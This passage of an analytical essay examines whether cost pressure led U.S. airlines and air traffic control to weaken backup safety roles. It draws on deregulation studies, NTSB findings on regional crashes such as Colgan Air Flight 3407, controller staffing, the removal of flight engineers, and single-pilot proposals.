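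Savage, using data up to 1996, found a less reassuring pattern. Accidents per departure fell by about 8% a year in the 1970s but by only 2% a year in the 1980s, and by the 1990s they were well above the level predicted by the 1960 to 1978 trend. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling until a run of major crashes in the mid-1990s. Savage thought accident rates had leveled off mainly because aviation technology was improving more slowly, and that it would be a stretch to blame deregulation. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), using data up to 2002, concluded in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978.

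If airlines were skimping on maintenance and training, accidents from equipment failure and pilot error should have become relatively more common. Rose reports that Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn compared 1970–78 with 1979–85 and found the opposite. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, and those that began with pilot error fell at least as much as the total. A study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines found that airlines waited longer between shop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so some of the earlier maintenance may have been unnecessary.

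Most studies found that new airlines had no more accidents per flight than established ones, but Oster and Zorn put the fatal accident rate of new airlines at 0.90 per million departures, against 0.22 for established ones. A few airlines with very bad records account for much of that difference. New airlines also had accidents from pilot error at nearly four times the rate of the largest established carriers, which might mean that the new airlines' pilots were less experienced or less well trained.

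Savage also describes how FAA inspection, an independent check on airlines, weakened after deregulation. The number of airlines grew while the FAA lost staff, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. The FAA admitted that it had not done most routine inspections. Accident rates in those years were not unusual. Savage thought the country had been lucky, and that airlines might have still been benefiting from earlier investments in good staff, training and aircraft. That is plausible, but a similar argument could be used to explain almost any case where safety cuts caused no visible harm.

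Savage made a rough estimate of the deaths caused by financial pressure. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection operated about 960,000 flights a year. At the average rate of 17.7 deaths per million flights, about 17 people would die on those flights each year. Rose's results imply an accident rate about 15% higher for airlines in severe financial trouble, which would add 2.5 deaths a year. After including the effects of new airlines and of replacing jets with commuter aircraft, Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year. He compared this with the 200 to 300 lives saved each year because cheaper fares led people to fly instead of drive.

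### The record of regional airlines

Commuter airlines were much more dangerous than jet airlines at the time of deregulation. From 1979 to 1985 they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the largest airlines, according to Rose. The gap then narrowed quickly. Savage attributed this mainly to larger turboprops replacing small piston-engined aircraft.

He also compared airlines' accidents and incidents between 1991 and 1995. Ten commuter carriers that operated under Part 121 had 2.4 per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.1 for established jet airlines and 7.6 for new jet airlines. This quick comparison didn't adjust for routes or for how fully each airline reported its incidents, but it is evidence against the idea that regional flying was generally unsafe.

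But a group of airlines can have a good average safety record even if its poorer members are at greater risk. In the result most relevant to regional airlines, Raghavan and Rhoades found that less profitable airlines had worse safety records, especially among the smaller regional carriers.

### Pilot pay and experience

After the Colgan crash in 2009, three senators asked whether accidents were related to pilots' pay and experience. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2011) examined 322 accidents on scheduled Part 121 passenger flights from 2000 to 2009 and could find no direct relationship. The pilots' total experience ranged from 325 flight hours to more than 38,000.

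This isn't evidence that experience doesn't matter, because the auditors had no comparison group of accident-free pilots and couldn't tell whether inexperienced pilots had more than their share of accidents. Without that group, they also couldn't conclude much from the finding that fewer accidents involved pilots with many hours in the type of aircraft they were flying, since there may have been fewer such pilots.

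The auditors collected flight hours and salaries for more than 1,900 working pilots at five airlines, but the regional sample is a weak baseline for the pilots in accidents. It came from just two airlines that had agreed to take part, where captains had worked for an average of 14 years. It also described the workforce in 2009, while the accidents were spread over a decade. Regional first officers in accidents averaged 3,021 hours, against 4,584 in the sample. Regional captains in accidents averaged 6,408, against 12,456. The gaps at mainline airlines were much smaller.

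The auditors had even less data on pay, because the FAA and accident investigators don't usually record what pilots earn. They asked two airlines for the salaries of pilots in major accidents, but one didn't respond and the other cited privacy.

Pay is a poor measure of a pilot's experience because airlines set it by seniority within the company and by type of aircraft. One regional first officer with more than 12,000 hours earned $34,174 in 2009, slightly below the regional average of $36,108. Mainline first officers averaged $108,242.

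### Why these studies can't isolate backup staff

Accidents are too rare to reveal small changes in risk. Researchers comparing two groups of flights with Rose's two accident rates, 3.42 and 3.17 per million, would need about 400 million flights in each group for the difference to be statistically significant. Part 121 airlines operated about 8 million flights a year in the mid-1990s, so each group would need 50 years of all their flights. The loss of a backup could be harder still to detect, because it matters only on flights where someone else has already made a mistake.

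Incidents are far more common than accidents, at 87 per million departures in the early 1980s, but they appear in the data only if someone reports them. Rose noted that careful airlines might report more of theirs. International flights in her data had only 1% to 5% of the incidents she would have expected on domestic flights, probably in part because many went unreported. If struggling airlines hide incidents, the true link with profit is stronger than she found. Backup staff whose job is to check are often the people who notice and report problems, so an airline that cuts them may record fewer incidents and look safer.

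Even a reliable link between profit and accidents wouldn't show how one leads to the other. Less profitable airlines might fly older aircraft, postpone repairs, shorten training or keep fewer reserve crews. Rose had no usable data on any of these, so she compared profit margins directly with accidents. Pérez-Granja and colleagues describe a 2013 study that included spending on safety. Airlines that spent more had fewer accidents, but the researchers found no direct link between financial condition and accidents. Airlines also spent more after accidents, which counts against the third premise, that only outside pressure reverses cuts.

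Pilots' opinions are the closest thing to direct evidence that checks had weakened. In a 1986 survey by their union, about half thought the aircraft they flew had too many postponed repairs, and one in ten reported frequent pressure to fly when required equipment wasn't working. Savage and Moses found that pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to consider their initial training inadequate and to think that maintenance had declined. The union was not neutral about deregulation, but that alone wouldn't explain why pilots at loss-making airlines were more critical than the rest. Those pilots may have had more grievances in general, since airlines that are losing money are also more likely to cut pilots' pay.

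## What failed in the regional airline accidents of 1991 to 2009

Crash investigations can sometimes show who should have caught a mistake and why that person missed it, which accident statistics can't. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates crashes, determines their probable cause, and makes safety recommendations to the FAA. Its findings on each regional crash help show which backup failed, whether the airline had removed or weakened it, and whether cost had anything to do with that.

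### Inspectors who joined in the work

On the night of September 10, 1991, mechanics at Continental Express in Houston began replacing the deicing boots on the tail of an Embraer 120, a 30-seat turboprop. The boots are rubber strips along the front edge of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. To replace a boot, mechanics must remove that front edge, which is held on by about 47 screws on top and another 47 on the bottom.

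According to the NTSB's *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), a quality control inspector finished his own work an hour before his shift ended and volunteered to help. He was the smallest person there, so he climbed on top of the tail and removed the upper screws on both sides. Before going home, he wrote in the inspectors' log that he had helped with the boots, but the next shift's inspector had come in early and read the log before he made the entry.

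The night shift didn't know anyone had started work on the left side. They replaced the right boot, postponed the left one, and sent the aircraft out for a 7 a.m. departure. The left front edge stayed on during the first flight. It tore off during a faster descent on the second, and the aircraft broke up in the air, killing all 14 people on board.

The NTSB wrote that the inspector, by acting as a mechanic, had "removed himself from functioning as an inspector". His position was staffed, and he had time to spare. A second inspector climbed onto the tail that night to help with the right side, but the aircraft was outside in the dark by then, and he didn't see the empty screw holes on the left. The airline's manual required a formal inspection after any work on the stabilizers, but he believed this didn't apply to the boots, so he gave the finished job only a cursory look.

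John Lauber, a board member who dissented from its findings, pointed out that Houston also lacked the lead mechanic and lead inspector that the manual called for. He thought the resulting confusion over who was in charge did more to cause the crash than any other factor. The majority put the workers' failure to follow procedures first and treated the failures of management and the FAA as contributing causes. An FAA inspector said the lack of a lead mechanic didn't violate the manual, because the post came from only one of the airlines that had merged into Continental Express, and supervisors did the job instead.

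FAA oversight had also weakened. The airline's fleet grew from about 45 aircraft to about 100 under the same FAA maintenance inspector, who for about a year was the only inspector at the airline's Houston headquarters. When the airline entered bankruptcy protection, he had to watch it more closely but got no extra help. He told investigators that he could complete the required number of inspections but could not do them in depth.

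The NTSB didn't connect the bankruptcy to the empty posts or to the errors that night, although we would expect a bankrupt airline to be under cost pressure. The flight also operated under Part 135, a separate set of rules for smaller aircraft, so the case is little evidence of how well Part 121 worked.

In January 2003 an inspector again became too involved in the work he was checking. An Air Midwest Beech 1900D, a 19-seat turboprop flying as US Airways Express, pitched up out of control on takeoff from Charlotte and crashed, killing all 21 people on board. Two nights earlier, at a maintenance base in Huntington, West Virginia, a mechanic had adjusted the cables that move the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose.

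The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) reports that the mechanic who adjusted the elevator had never done this maintenance check before, so the inspector on duty was training him. The two discussed which steps of the procedure to skip, and the inspector then approved the result. The adjustment had halved the elevator's downward travel, to about 7 degrees. One of the nine steps they skipped would probably have revealed this.

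The aircraft made nine flights without trouble. On the tenth, its load was too far to the rear, partly because the airline and the FAA had assumed unrealistic average weights. Neither fault would have caused the crash without the other.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, pointed out that the ban on inspecting one's own work didn't explicitly stop an inspector from checking work he had just taught someone to do. The FAA investigated the inspector and found no violation. Having the same person teach and inspect the work was a common-cause failure, because if he misunderstood the procedure, he would teach the mechanic the same mistake and then fail to notice it.

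There is more evidence of thin staffing at Huntington than at Houston. Air Midwest had hired Raytheon Aerospace to run maintenance at Huntington, and Raytheon got its mechanics from a third company. These mechanics stayed for about three months on average, and the five on duty that night had been there between two and seven weeks. The only Air Midwest employee at the base normally worked days, while the mechanics worked nights.

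In November 2002, the airline's auditor found that the Huntington maintenance station had one inspector and one foreman and needed two of each. On January 3, 2003, five days before the crash, the contractor's site manager replied that he had increased the maintenance staff by 20%. He had hired two mechanics, but no inspector or foreman.

This is close to what the first premise predicts, since the new jobs went to people who do the work and not to people who check it. But the NTSB doesn't explain the choice, and the contractor might have found mechanics easier to hire. Maintenance staff said nobody pressured them to return aircraft to service, but they worked very long hours. The inspector's time cards include a 19-hour shift that ended at noon on the day before he began the faulty job, although he said nothing had affected his performance.

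Cost was probably one reason Air Midwest used contractors. DOT Inspector General Scovel told a House subcommittee that airlines were outsourcing more maintenance to save money and that regionals outsourced as much as half of theirs (*Regional Air Carriers and Pilot Workforce Issues*, 2009). But the NTSB criticized Air Midwest for not supervising its contractor properly. A month after the crash, the airline moved its site managers at all its maintenance bases to the night shift, which it could have done earlier without hiring anyone.

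### Two pilots with the same problem

In October 2004, two regional airline flights crashed in Missouri within a week. Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701, which was moving an aircraft without passengers, crashed at Jefferson City, killing both pilots. Corporate Airlines Flight 5966 crashed at Kirksville, killing 13 people. Scovel listed the pilots' unprofessional behavior as a factor in both accidents. He also listed poor flying and departures from standard procedures in the Pinnacle crash, and fatigue in the Corporate crash.

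Each aircraft had the two pilots that the law requires. But a first officer who joins in a captain's unprofessional behavior isn't checking it, and two tired pilots are likely to miss the same things. Scovel's summary doesn't connect the Pinnacle crash to cost. Fatigue at Corporate could be connected, because regional pilots often make many short flights in a day, and studies by NASA and others have found that this can tire them. Scovel doesn't say whether the airline's schedule was to blame.

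### Colgan Air Flight 3407

The evidence is much fuller for Colgan Air Flight 3407, which left Newark for Buffalo on the evening of February 12, 2009, about two hours late. The aircraft was a Bombardier Q400, a 74-seat turboprop flying as Continental Connection. The captain, 47, was flying. The first officer, 24, was the monitoring pilot, and her duties included telling him if the airspeed was off by more than 10 knots during the approach.

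Ice on the wings makes an aircraft stall (lose lift because the air no longer flows smoothly over the wings) at a higher speed, so the Q400 has a switch that makes the stall warning come on earlier in icy conditions. Pilots who use it have to fly the approach 15 to 25 knots faster. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the switch was on during Flight 3407, but the crew didn't enter the keyword for ice when they requested their landing speeds from a computer system, so it gave them 118 knots instead of 138.

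Near Buffalo, the captain reduced power and called for the flaps, and the crew lowered the landing gear. The plane slowed from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute. A red and black bar on each pilot's airspeed display showed that the plane was getting too slow, but the first officer gave no warning.

The stick shaker, which vibrates the control columns to warn of a stall, came on at 131 knots, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain should have lowered the nose and added power. He added power but pulled back on the controls, which raised the nose and slowed the aircraft until it stalled. A second device, the stick pusher, activated three times to push the nose down. The first officer retracted the flaps, though the captain hadn't asked her to. Twenty-seven seconds after the first warning, the aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

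The NTSB named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. It listed four contributing factors: both pilots' failure to monitor the airspeed, their breach of the rule against unnecessary conversation below 10,000 feet, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in ice. In that conversation, about six minutes before the crash, the first officer told the captain that she had never seen icing conditions before she joined Colgan a year earlier.

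The backup that failed was the second pilot, although several captains thought she was good enough to be promoted. She had flown the Q400 for 774 hours, compared with the captain's 111. Both pilots had well over 1,500 total flight hours, which Congress later made the general minimum for first officers.

Neither Colgan pilot lived near Newark. The first officer had just moved to her parents' home near Seattle. She traveled to work overnight on two cargo flights, changing in Memphis, and landed at 6:23 a.m. on the day of the crash. She slept for about 90 minutes on the first flight and, by her own account, for all of the second, which took about two hours. She later texted that she had napped for six hours on a recliner in the crew room.

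The captain commuted from the Tampa area. According to a colleague, he had slept in the crew room three nights before the crash. Investigators couldn't find out where he spent the night before the crash, but he logged into the company's computer system at 9:51 p.m., 3:10 a.m. and 7:26 a.m., so he can't have slept for much more than five hours at a stretch.

The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it couldn't determine how much this contributed to their mistakes, and it left fatigue out of the probable cause. A stricter limit on duty time would have made no difference to either pilot that day, because the captain had been off duty for more than 21 hours and the first officer for more than three days.

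On the cockpit voice recording, the first officer said she had earned $15,800 before tax in the previous year, and the captain said he had earned about $60,000. While they waited to take off, she said that she felt ill and wouldn't have come to work if she had felt like that at home, but "if I call in sick now I've got to put myself in a hotel". This is the most direct connection between money and safety in any of these accidents. The first officer was responsible for checking the captain, and when she was deciding whether she was fit to fly, the cost of a hotel room was one of her reasons to carry on.

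Low pay does not fully explain the crash. The first officer had moved partly to be near her family, and had transferred from Norfolk to Newark because it was easier to reach from Seattle. Her husband said their finances were stable. The captain earned nearly four times as much and still slept in the crew room. A colleague said he was trying to avoid paying for a "crash pad", the shared lodging many commuting pilots rent.

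Of Colgan's 137 pilots at Newark, 93 described themselves as commuters, and 29 had addresses at least 1,000 miles away. One pilot blamed the commuting on the high cost of living around Newark and Colgan's low wages. Better-paid pilots commute too, but they can more easily afford a place to sleep when they arrive.

Colgan prohibited pilots from sleeping overnight in the Newark crew room and threatened to dismiss those who did. Both pilots on the accident flight had acknowledged the rule. The company didn't pay for lodging at a pilot's home base, and the chief pilot at Newark said the company didn't get involved in rest beyond what the FAA required. Its 2006 handbook told pilots not to commute on the day they were due to work, but Colgan had removed that sentence by 2008.

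Colgan pilots could declare themselves too tired to fly by notifying the company and filling out a form. The chief pilot said only about a dozen had done so between May 2008 and the month of the crash. The company gave pilots no information on preventing fatigue. Its flight safety manager had been working on a pamphlet, but the vice president for safety said the company didn't use it because it focused on changing duty times and report periods, which wasn't feasible.

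In December 2009, ten months after the crash of Flight 3407, Colgan told its crews that most of their recent fatigue calls were "frivolous". It would no longer accept a call from anyone who had just had 12 hours of rest or was returning from days off, unless there were mitigating circumstances. Under that rule, neither pilot of Flight 3407 would normally have been able to call in fatigued.

The captain failed four FAA flight tests between 1991 and 2007. He had failed three of them before he applied to Colgan in 2005, but disclosed only one. In Colgan's own checks, he had to repeat part of a test in 2005, failed a routine test in 2006, and failed his first attempt to qualify as captain in 2007. That last failure seems to be the same one as his fourth FAA failure. Each time, Colgan gave him more training or a second attempt, and he passed. Instructors who worked with him later spoke well of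 him.

These tests caught his weaknesses, but each led only to a retest. Colgan may have kept a weak pilot because replacing him would have been expensive, but there is no direct evidence of that. It's easier to see how a cheap procedural change could have helped. After the crash, Colgan added the icing switch to its approach checklist and required both pilots to respond to it.

### Six regional accidents in a row

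Scovel testified in June 2009 that the last six fatal Part 121 accidents had all involved regional airlines. The factors listed for Colgan are preliminary because the NTSB hadn't yet finished its investigation.

| Date | Airline | Deaths | Factors Scovel listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Air Midwest | 21 | Poor oversight of outsourced maintenance |
| October 2004 | Pinnacle | 2 | Unprofessional behavior, departures from procedure, poor airmanship |
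| October 2004 | Corporate Airlines | 13 | Unprofessional behavior, fatigue |
| December 2005 | Chalk's Ocean Airways | 20 | Deficient maintenance program |
| August 2006 | Comair | 49 | Pilot performance, conversation while taxiing |
| February 2009 | Colgan Air | 50 | Undetermined, with questions about training and fatigue |

Regional airlines operated about half of all scheduled flights at the time. If their flights had been as safe as mainline flights, the chance of six accidents in a row all being regional would have been about 1 in 64. That chance falls to 1 in 244 if the regionals' share of flights is 40% and rises to 1 in 19 if it is 61%. Those were their shares of the four big carriers' advertised flights in 2000 and 2011.

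Even 1 in 64 overstates the evidence, because counting back only as far as the last mainline accident will always produce an unbroken run. The list also leaves out a Southwest Airlines jet that slid off a runway in Chicago in December 2005 and killed a boy in a car. Including that accident, six of the seven were regional, and chance alone would make at least six of seven regional 1 time in 16. In January 2009, a US Airways jet came down in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, but a single death would have ended the run a month before the Colgan crash.

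Two of the six are also poor examples of contract flying for a mainline carrier. The Pinnacle flight had no passengers, and Chalk's was a seaplane operator that flew under its own name. I think the list is a good reason to investigate regional airlines, but it is weak evidence that they were more dangerous, and it doesn't show whether labor costs were the reason.

### The industry's reply

A week after Scovel's testimony, Cohen (2009) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Roger Cohen, President of the Regional Airline Association* that regional and mainline carriers followed the same safety rules and received the same oversight. The rules were formally the same, but Scovel had told the House that they required 80 hours of initial ground training for turboprop pilots and 120 for jet pilots. About 23% of regional aircraft were turboprops, including the one that crashed near Buffalo.

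Cohen also said regional pilots were much more experienced than the law required, averaging 8,500 flight hours for captains and 3,075 for first officers. Colgan's captain had 3,379 hours and his first officer 2,244, so the averages are a poor guide to this crew's experience.

Cohen put average salaries at $76,000 for captains and $32,000 for first officers, and compared the first officers' average with what paramedics earn. The first officer of Flight 3407 had earned about half of that $32,000 in her first year. Cohen described commuting as a perk that pilots valued, and said it was "not necessitated by economics", since regionals had crew bases in many affordable places. The first officer's choice of Newark gives this claim some support, but Newark was not affordable, and the airline still needed pilots there.

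Cohen claimed that tired pilots could drop a trip without punishment because airlines kept backup crews for that purpose. This is a real safeguard, but it works only if pilots use it. A first officer who would have to pay for a hotel near her base had a reason not to drop a trip, even if her employer never punished anyone for it.

The association offered to study fatigue and create a fatigue awareness program. It also proposed a single database of pilot records, background checks covering ten years instead of five, random fatigue tests, possible limits on commuting before work, and the use of cockpit recordings to prevent accidents. The database would have addressed a gap, since the FAA kept records of failed flight tests separately from the records the law made available to airlines. None of the proposals involved higher pay, hotel rooms or more staff.

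### Did airlines weaken the checks they couldn't remove?

In all four accidents where Scovel listed pilot performance or behavior, or raised questions about training and fatigue, the aircraft had its two required pilots. At both Houston and Huntington, an inspector approved the work. Airlines or their contractors left empty the posts that regulators hadn't insisted on: the lead mechanic and lead inspector at Continental Express, and the second inspector and foreman that Air Midwest's auditor wanted. We would expect this pattern if firms leave out optional safety roles and let the compulsory ones weaken.

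That pattern was partly inevitable, though, because the law required two pilots on these flights, so any failure of the second pilot had to involve someone who was present but ineffective. We can't infer from these accidents whether airlines would have removed first officers if the law had let them.

The airlines also may not have been mainly responsible for weakening these safeguards. The inspector in Houston volunteered to help, and the Pinnacle pilots were responsible for their own behavior. The case against the employer is strongest at Air Midwest, where an audit had recommended more checkers and the contractor hired more mechanics. Colgan's pay and its policies on lodging and fatigue made it harder for tired or sick pilots to avoid flying, but the pilots also made their own choices.

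The NTSB didn't name cost in the probable cause of the Continental Express, Air Midwest or Colgan accidents. That is only weak evidence that cost didn't matter, because the board explains crashes and doesn't normally examine why an airline set its wages or staffing where it did. A bigger problem is that these investigations began with crashes, so they don't show how many other inspectors helped with repairs, or how many other first officers commuted overnight on cargo planes, without an accident.

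## Safety roles lost without cost pressure, or removed without harm

In aviation, some backup safety roles have disappeared where nobody saved money, and firms have removed some without harm. Both facts weaken the argument that cost pressure erodes backup safety roles.

### Two jobs for one controller at Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. The control tower had one position for airplanes taking off and landing and another for helicopters, but that night one controller was working both.

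Under the tower's written procedures, the helicopter position should normally have had its own controller until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the tower had combined the two positions at 3:40 p.m., five hours before the collision, and had staffed them separately for only about 80 minutes that day. Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for seven airplanes and five helicopters. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes earlier. He had considered asking to split the positions, but then a helicopter left the area.

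Three certified controllers and a trainee who could have helped were on break. The NTSB's chairwoman told Congress that the board had found the tower below its overall staffing target, but with enough staff that night to fill the helicopter position separately from the one it was combined with (Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The board concluded that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and hurt his performance, and that the traffic called for two controllers. A separate helicopter controller "might" have given the helicopter crew an earlier and more effective warning.

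If the second controller wasn't removed to save money, convenience and habit were probably the reasons. Some controllers preferred the combined position because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, and one said it gave him a fuller picture of the traffic. Supervisors could combine the positions at their own discretion, and the one on duty considered doing so standard. The tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log the times of these combinations in 2023 and the reasons for them in 2024, so investigators couldn't find out why the positions had been combined that afternoon. This looks like the drift Rasmussen described.

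Two other checks had weakened. The supervisor could have split the positions at any time, but he had been working for over four hours, more than two of them as supervisor. Under their union contract, controllers shouldn't work more than two hours without a break, but the contract doesn't cover supervisors. The NTSB thought that his long stint and his complacency had probably made him less alert. He recalled the tower handling one helicopter at a time.

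An assistant was also supposed to watch for conflicts. Because the positions were combined, she also had to monitor the helicopters, and she was writing notes about them as the two aircraft converged. The heavy traffic therefore overloaded both the controller and his backup.

Time pressure played a part. The tower routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding airplanes because this kept traffic moving. One Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes asked for this responsibility before he could see the other aircraft, because the controller might otherwise make him wait. The NTSB named the reliance on pilots' eyesight as a cause of the collision, and listed the airport's unsustainable arrival rate and the airlines' scheduling as contributing factors. The commercial pressure at Washington therefore came from the volume of flights, not from labor costs.

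The combined positions were only one of several causes. The first cause the NTSB listed was the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, along with its failure to act on warnings about the route. The board found nothing wrong with the PSA pilots' qualifications and thought they were unlikely to have been tired. The accident involved a regional airline, but the airline's own labor costs don't explain it.

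### One controller at Lexington

When Comair Flight 5191 crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, the tower also had one controller doing two jobs. The pilots were supposed to use runway 22 but lined up before dawn on runway 26, which was too short for their jet. The controller cleared them for takeoff without noticing the mistake, then turned to an administrative task. The crash killed 49 people.

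A year earlier, after a controller working alone at Raleigh-Durham made a serious error, an FAA executive had told managers that towers like Lexington's, which also handle radar, should have two controllers overnight. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* blamed the pilots for not checking which runway they were on. It listed two contributing factors, the pilots' unnecessary conversation and the FAA's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. It said only that "it cannot be determined" whether the decision to use one controller contributed.

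The main reason to doubt that a second controller would have prevented the accident was that this person would have been downstairs at the radar screen, not looking out of the window, as an NTSB investigator told the board (Government Executive, *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing*, 2007). But the NTSB also found that the controller on duty missed the pilots' stop at the wrong runway partly because he was paying more attention to his radar duties. A colleague on radar would have freed him to look outside. However, he was doing paperwork during the takeoff itself, and he didn't consistently watch takeoffs. The president of the controllers' union was sure that a second controller would have prevented the accident, as Claims Journal (2008) reported when the union asked the NTSB to reconsider. The evidence doesn't justify that certainty, though a second controller might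 have helped.

Unlike Washington, Lexington was short of staff. Nine months before the crash, its manager had written that staffing "rarely allows for a second controller" overnight. After the crash, the tower hired six more controllers. The FAA has no competitors, so this wasn't competitive cost pressure, but here too the manager could get the staff he needed only after people had died.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of Staffing at FAA's Combined Radar Approach Control and Tower* (2007) found that 234 of 2,100 midnight shifts at 15 similar towers, or 11%, had only one controller. More than half of those shifts were at one tower in Duluth, Minnesota, so the figure for all 62 such towers could have been between 1% and 22%. The FAA had given its instruction only orally and hadn't checked whether towers followed it.

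The auditors also found that at several towers, the two controllers on duty routinely combined all the positions and took turns, one working while the other had a break. A headcount can therefore miss the removal of a role as well as its weakening. It can still be unclear who is doing which job. After an Air Canada flight hit a fire truck on a runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport in 2026, Homendy said staffing had been normal, but investigators had conflicting information about who was doing the ground controller's job (*NTSB Says LaGuardia Tower Staffing Normal but Concerns Remain*).

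### How airlines lost the flight engineer

The flight engineer is a good test of the second premise, that cutting backup staff raises the risk of accidents. Large airliners used to carry this third crew member to manage the engines, fuel and other systems, and to help watch for problems. Airlines wanted to cut the job to save money, pilots' and engineers' unions fought to keep it, and the airlines won.

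In 1948, federal regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The FAA replaced this rule in 1965 with an assessment of each aircraft's workload, and then approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. Union pressure kept a third crew member in many 737s for years. Federal arbitrators imposed a third crew member at United in 1970, and pilots at Wien, an Alaskan carrier, went on strike in 1977 when the company dropped theirs. By 1979, only United and Western still flew the 737 with a crew of three.

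The dispute intensified again when the FAA approved the larger DC-9-80 for two pilots in 1980. President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size in March 1981, as part of a deal that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They concluded unanimously in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety didn't justify a third crew member.

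The study compared accidents on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted an accident as crew-related if the NTSB had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accidents, 1971–80 | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

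Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. Such injuries have little to do with crew size. Three-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per hour, but McLucas and colleagues considered accidents per departure a fairer measure, because most accidents happen near airports.

The accident record does not conclusively show that crews of two were as safe as crews of three. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with crews of two and about 51 with crews of three. With so few accidents, crews of two could have had a true accident rate per departure a third higher than crews of three without the data revealing it. The aircraft also differed in size, age and flight length.

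Some evidence suggested that the third person caught mistakes. Crews of two reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than crews of three. In near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to react, the third crew member saw it first in 37% of cases, about what we would expect if all three were equally likely to see it first. However, the pilots might have seen it even without the third crew member.

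McLucas and colleagues cited an NTSB study of approach and landing accidents. In 12 accidents involving three-person crews, the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation only twice. This isn't a fair measure of the role's value, because a warning that prevented an accident wouldn't appear in a study of accidents.

The best argument for removing the flight engineer was that automation had taken over much of the work. Manufacturers also put the controls within the two pilots' reach, and the FAA tested the workload in simulated airline service, including equipment failures and a pilot's incapacitation. McLucas and colleagues thought it was better to remove any remaining distractions than to hand them to a third person. But they also urged the FAA to make sure that new competition didn't push airlines into lowering their standards.

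As two-pilot jets spread in the 1980s, accident rates kept falling, though more slowly than before. This doesn't prove that the change was harmless, since the two-pilot jets were also newer and better equipped, but any harm was too small to stop the overall improvement. The US pilots' union, ALPA, now says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it accepted the change after testing had shown a crew of two to be safe. Firms removed this backup role partly to save money, and there is no clear sign that anyone other than the flight engineers was worse off.

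### Proposals to fly with one pilot

Manufacturers have proposed reducing cockpit crews further. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, studied two versions of this. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested, and both would be present for takeoff and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would operate the whole flight alone.

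EASA cited possible "safety and efficiency gains" as a reason to study the idea. Resting during the cruise would save money mainly on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping. It would save regional airlines almost nothing, because their flights are short and would still need two pilots.

Flying entire flights with one pilot would save them far more. If SkyWest had needed only half its pilots in 2025, and each cost as much as its average employee, it would have saved about $265 million, or roughly 40% of its operating profit. Its mainline partners would probably claim much of that saving when they renegotiated their contracts.

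Unions have a financial interest in keeping two pilots, but their objections deserve an answer. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Safety Starts With 2* calls reducing the crew "cost-cutting sold as innovation". ALPA argues that the second pilot watches for errors, shares the work when something goes wrong, and can take over at once if the other falls ill. It adds that pilots sitting side by side communicate through nods and gestures, which a remote colleague would miss. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but denies that it can make up for losing one of the pilots.

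A white paper published by Cleared to Dream makes a less convincing argument. It estimates that when pilots intervene, 99.9994% of malfunctions don't lead to an accident. Those flights had at least two pilots, so the figure shows that crews handle malfunctions well, but not how much worse a single pilot would do.

EASA's study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Center, ended in 2025 without supporting either version. It found that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported. The agency paused its work on new rules. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can help manage a lone pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

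EASA found that nobody had shown flying with one pilot to be as safe as flying with two, but it did not find that one pilot is unsafe. McLucas and colleagues had treated the lack of a clear difference between crews of two and three as support for two. They had grounds to do so because airlines had already made more than 19 million departures with two-person crews, whereas there is no such record for large airliners with one pilot.

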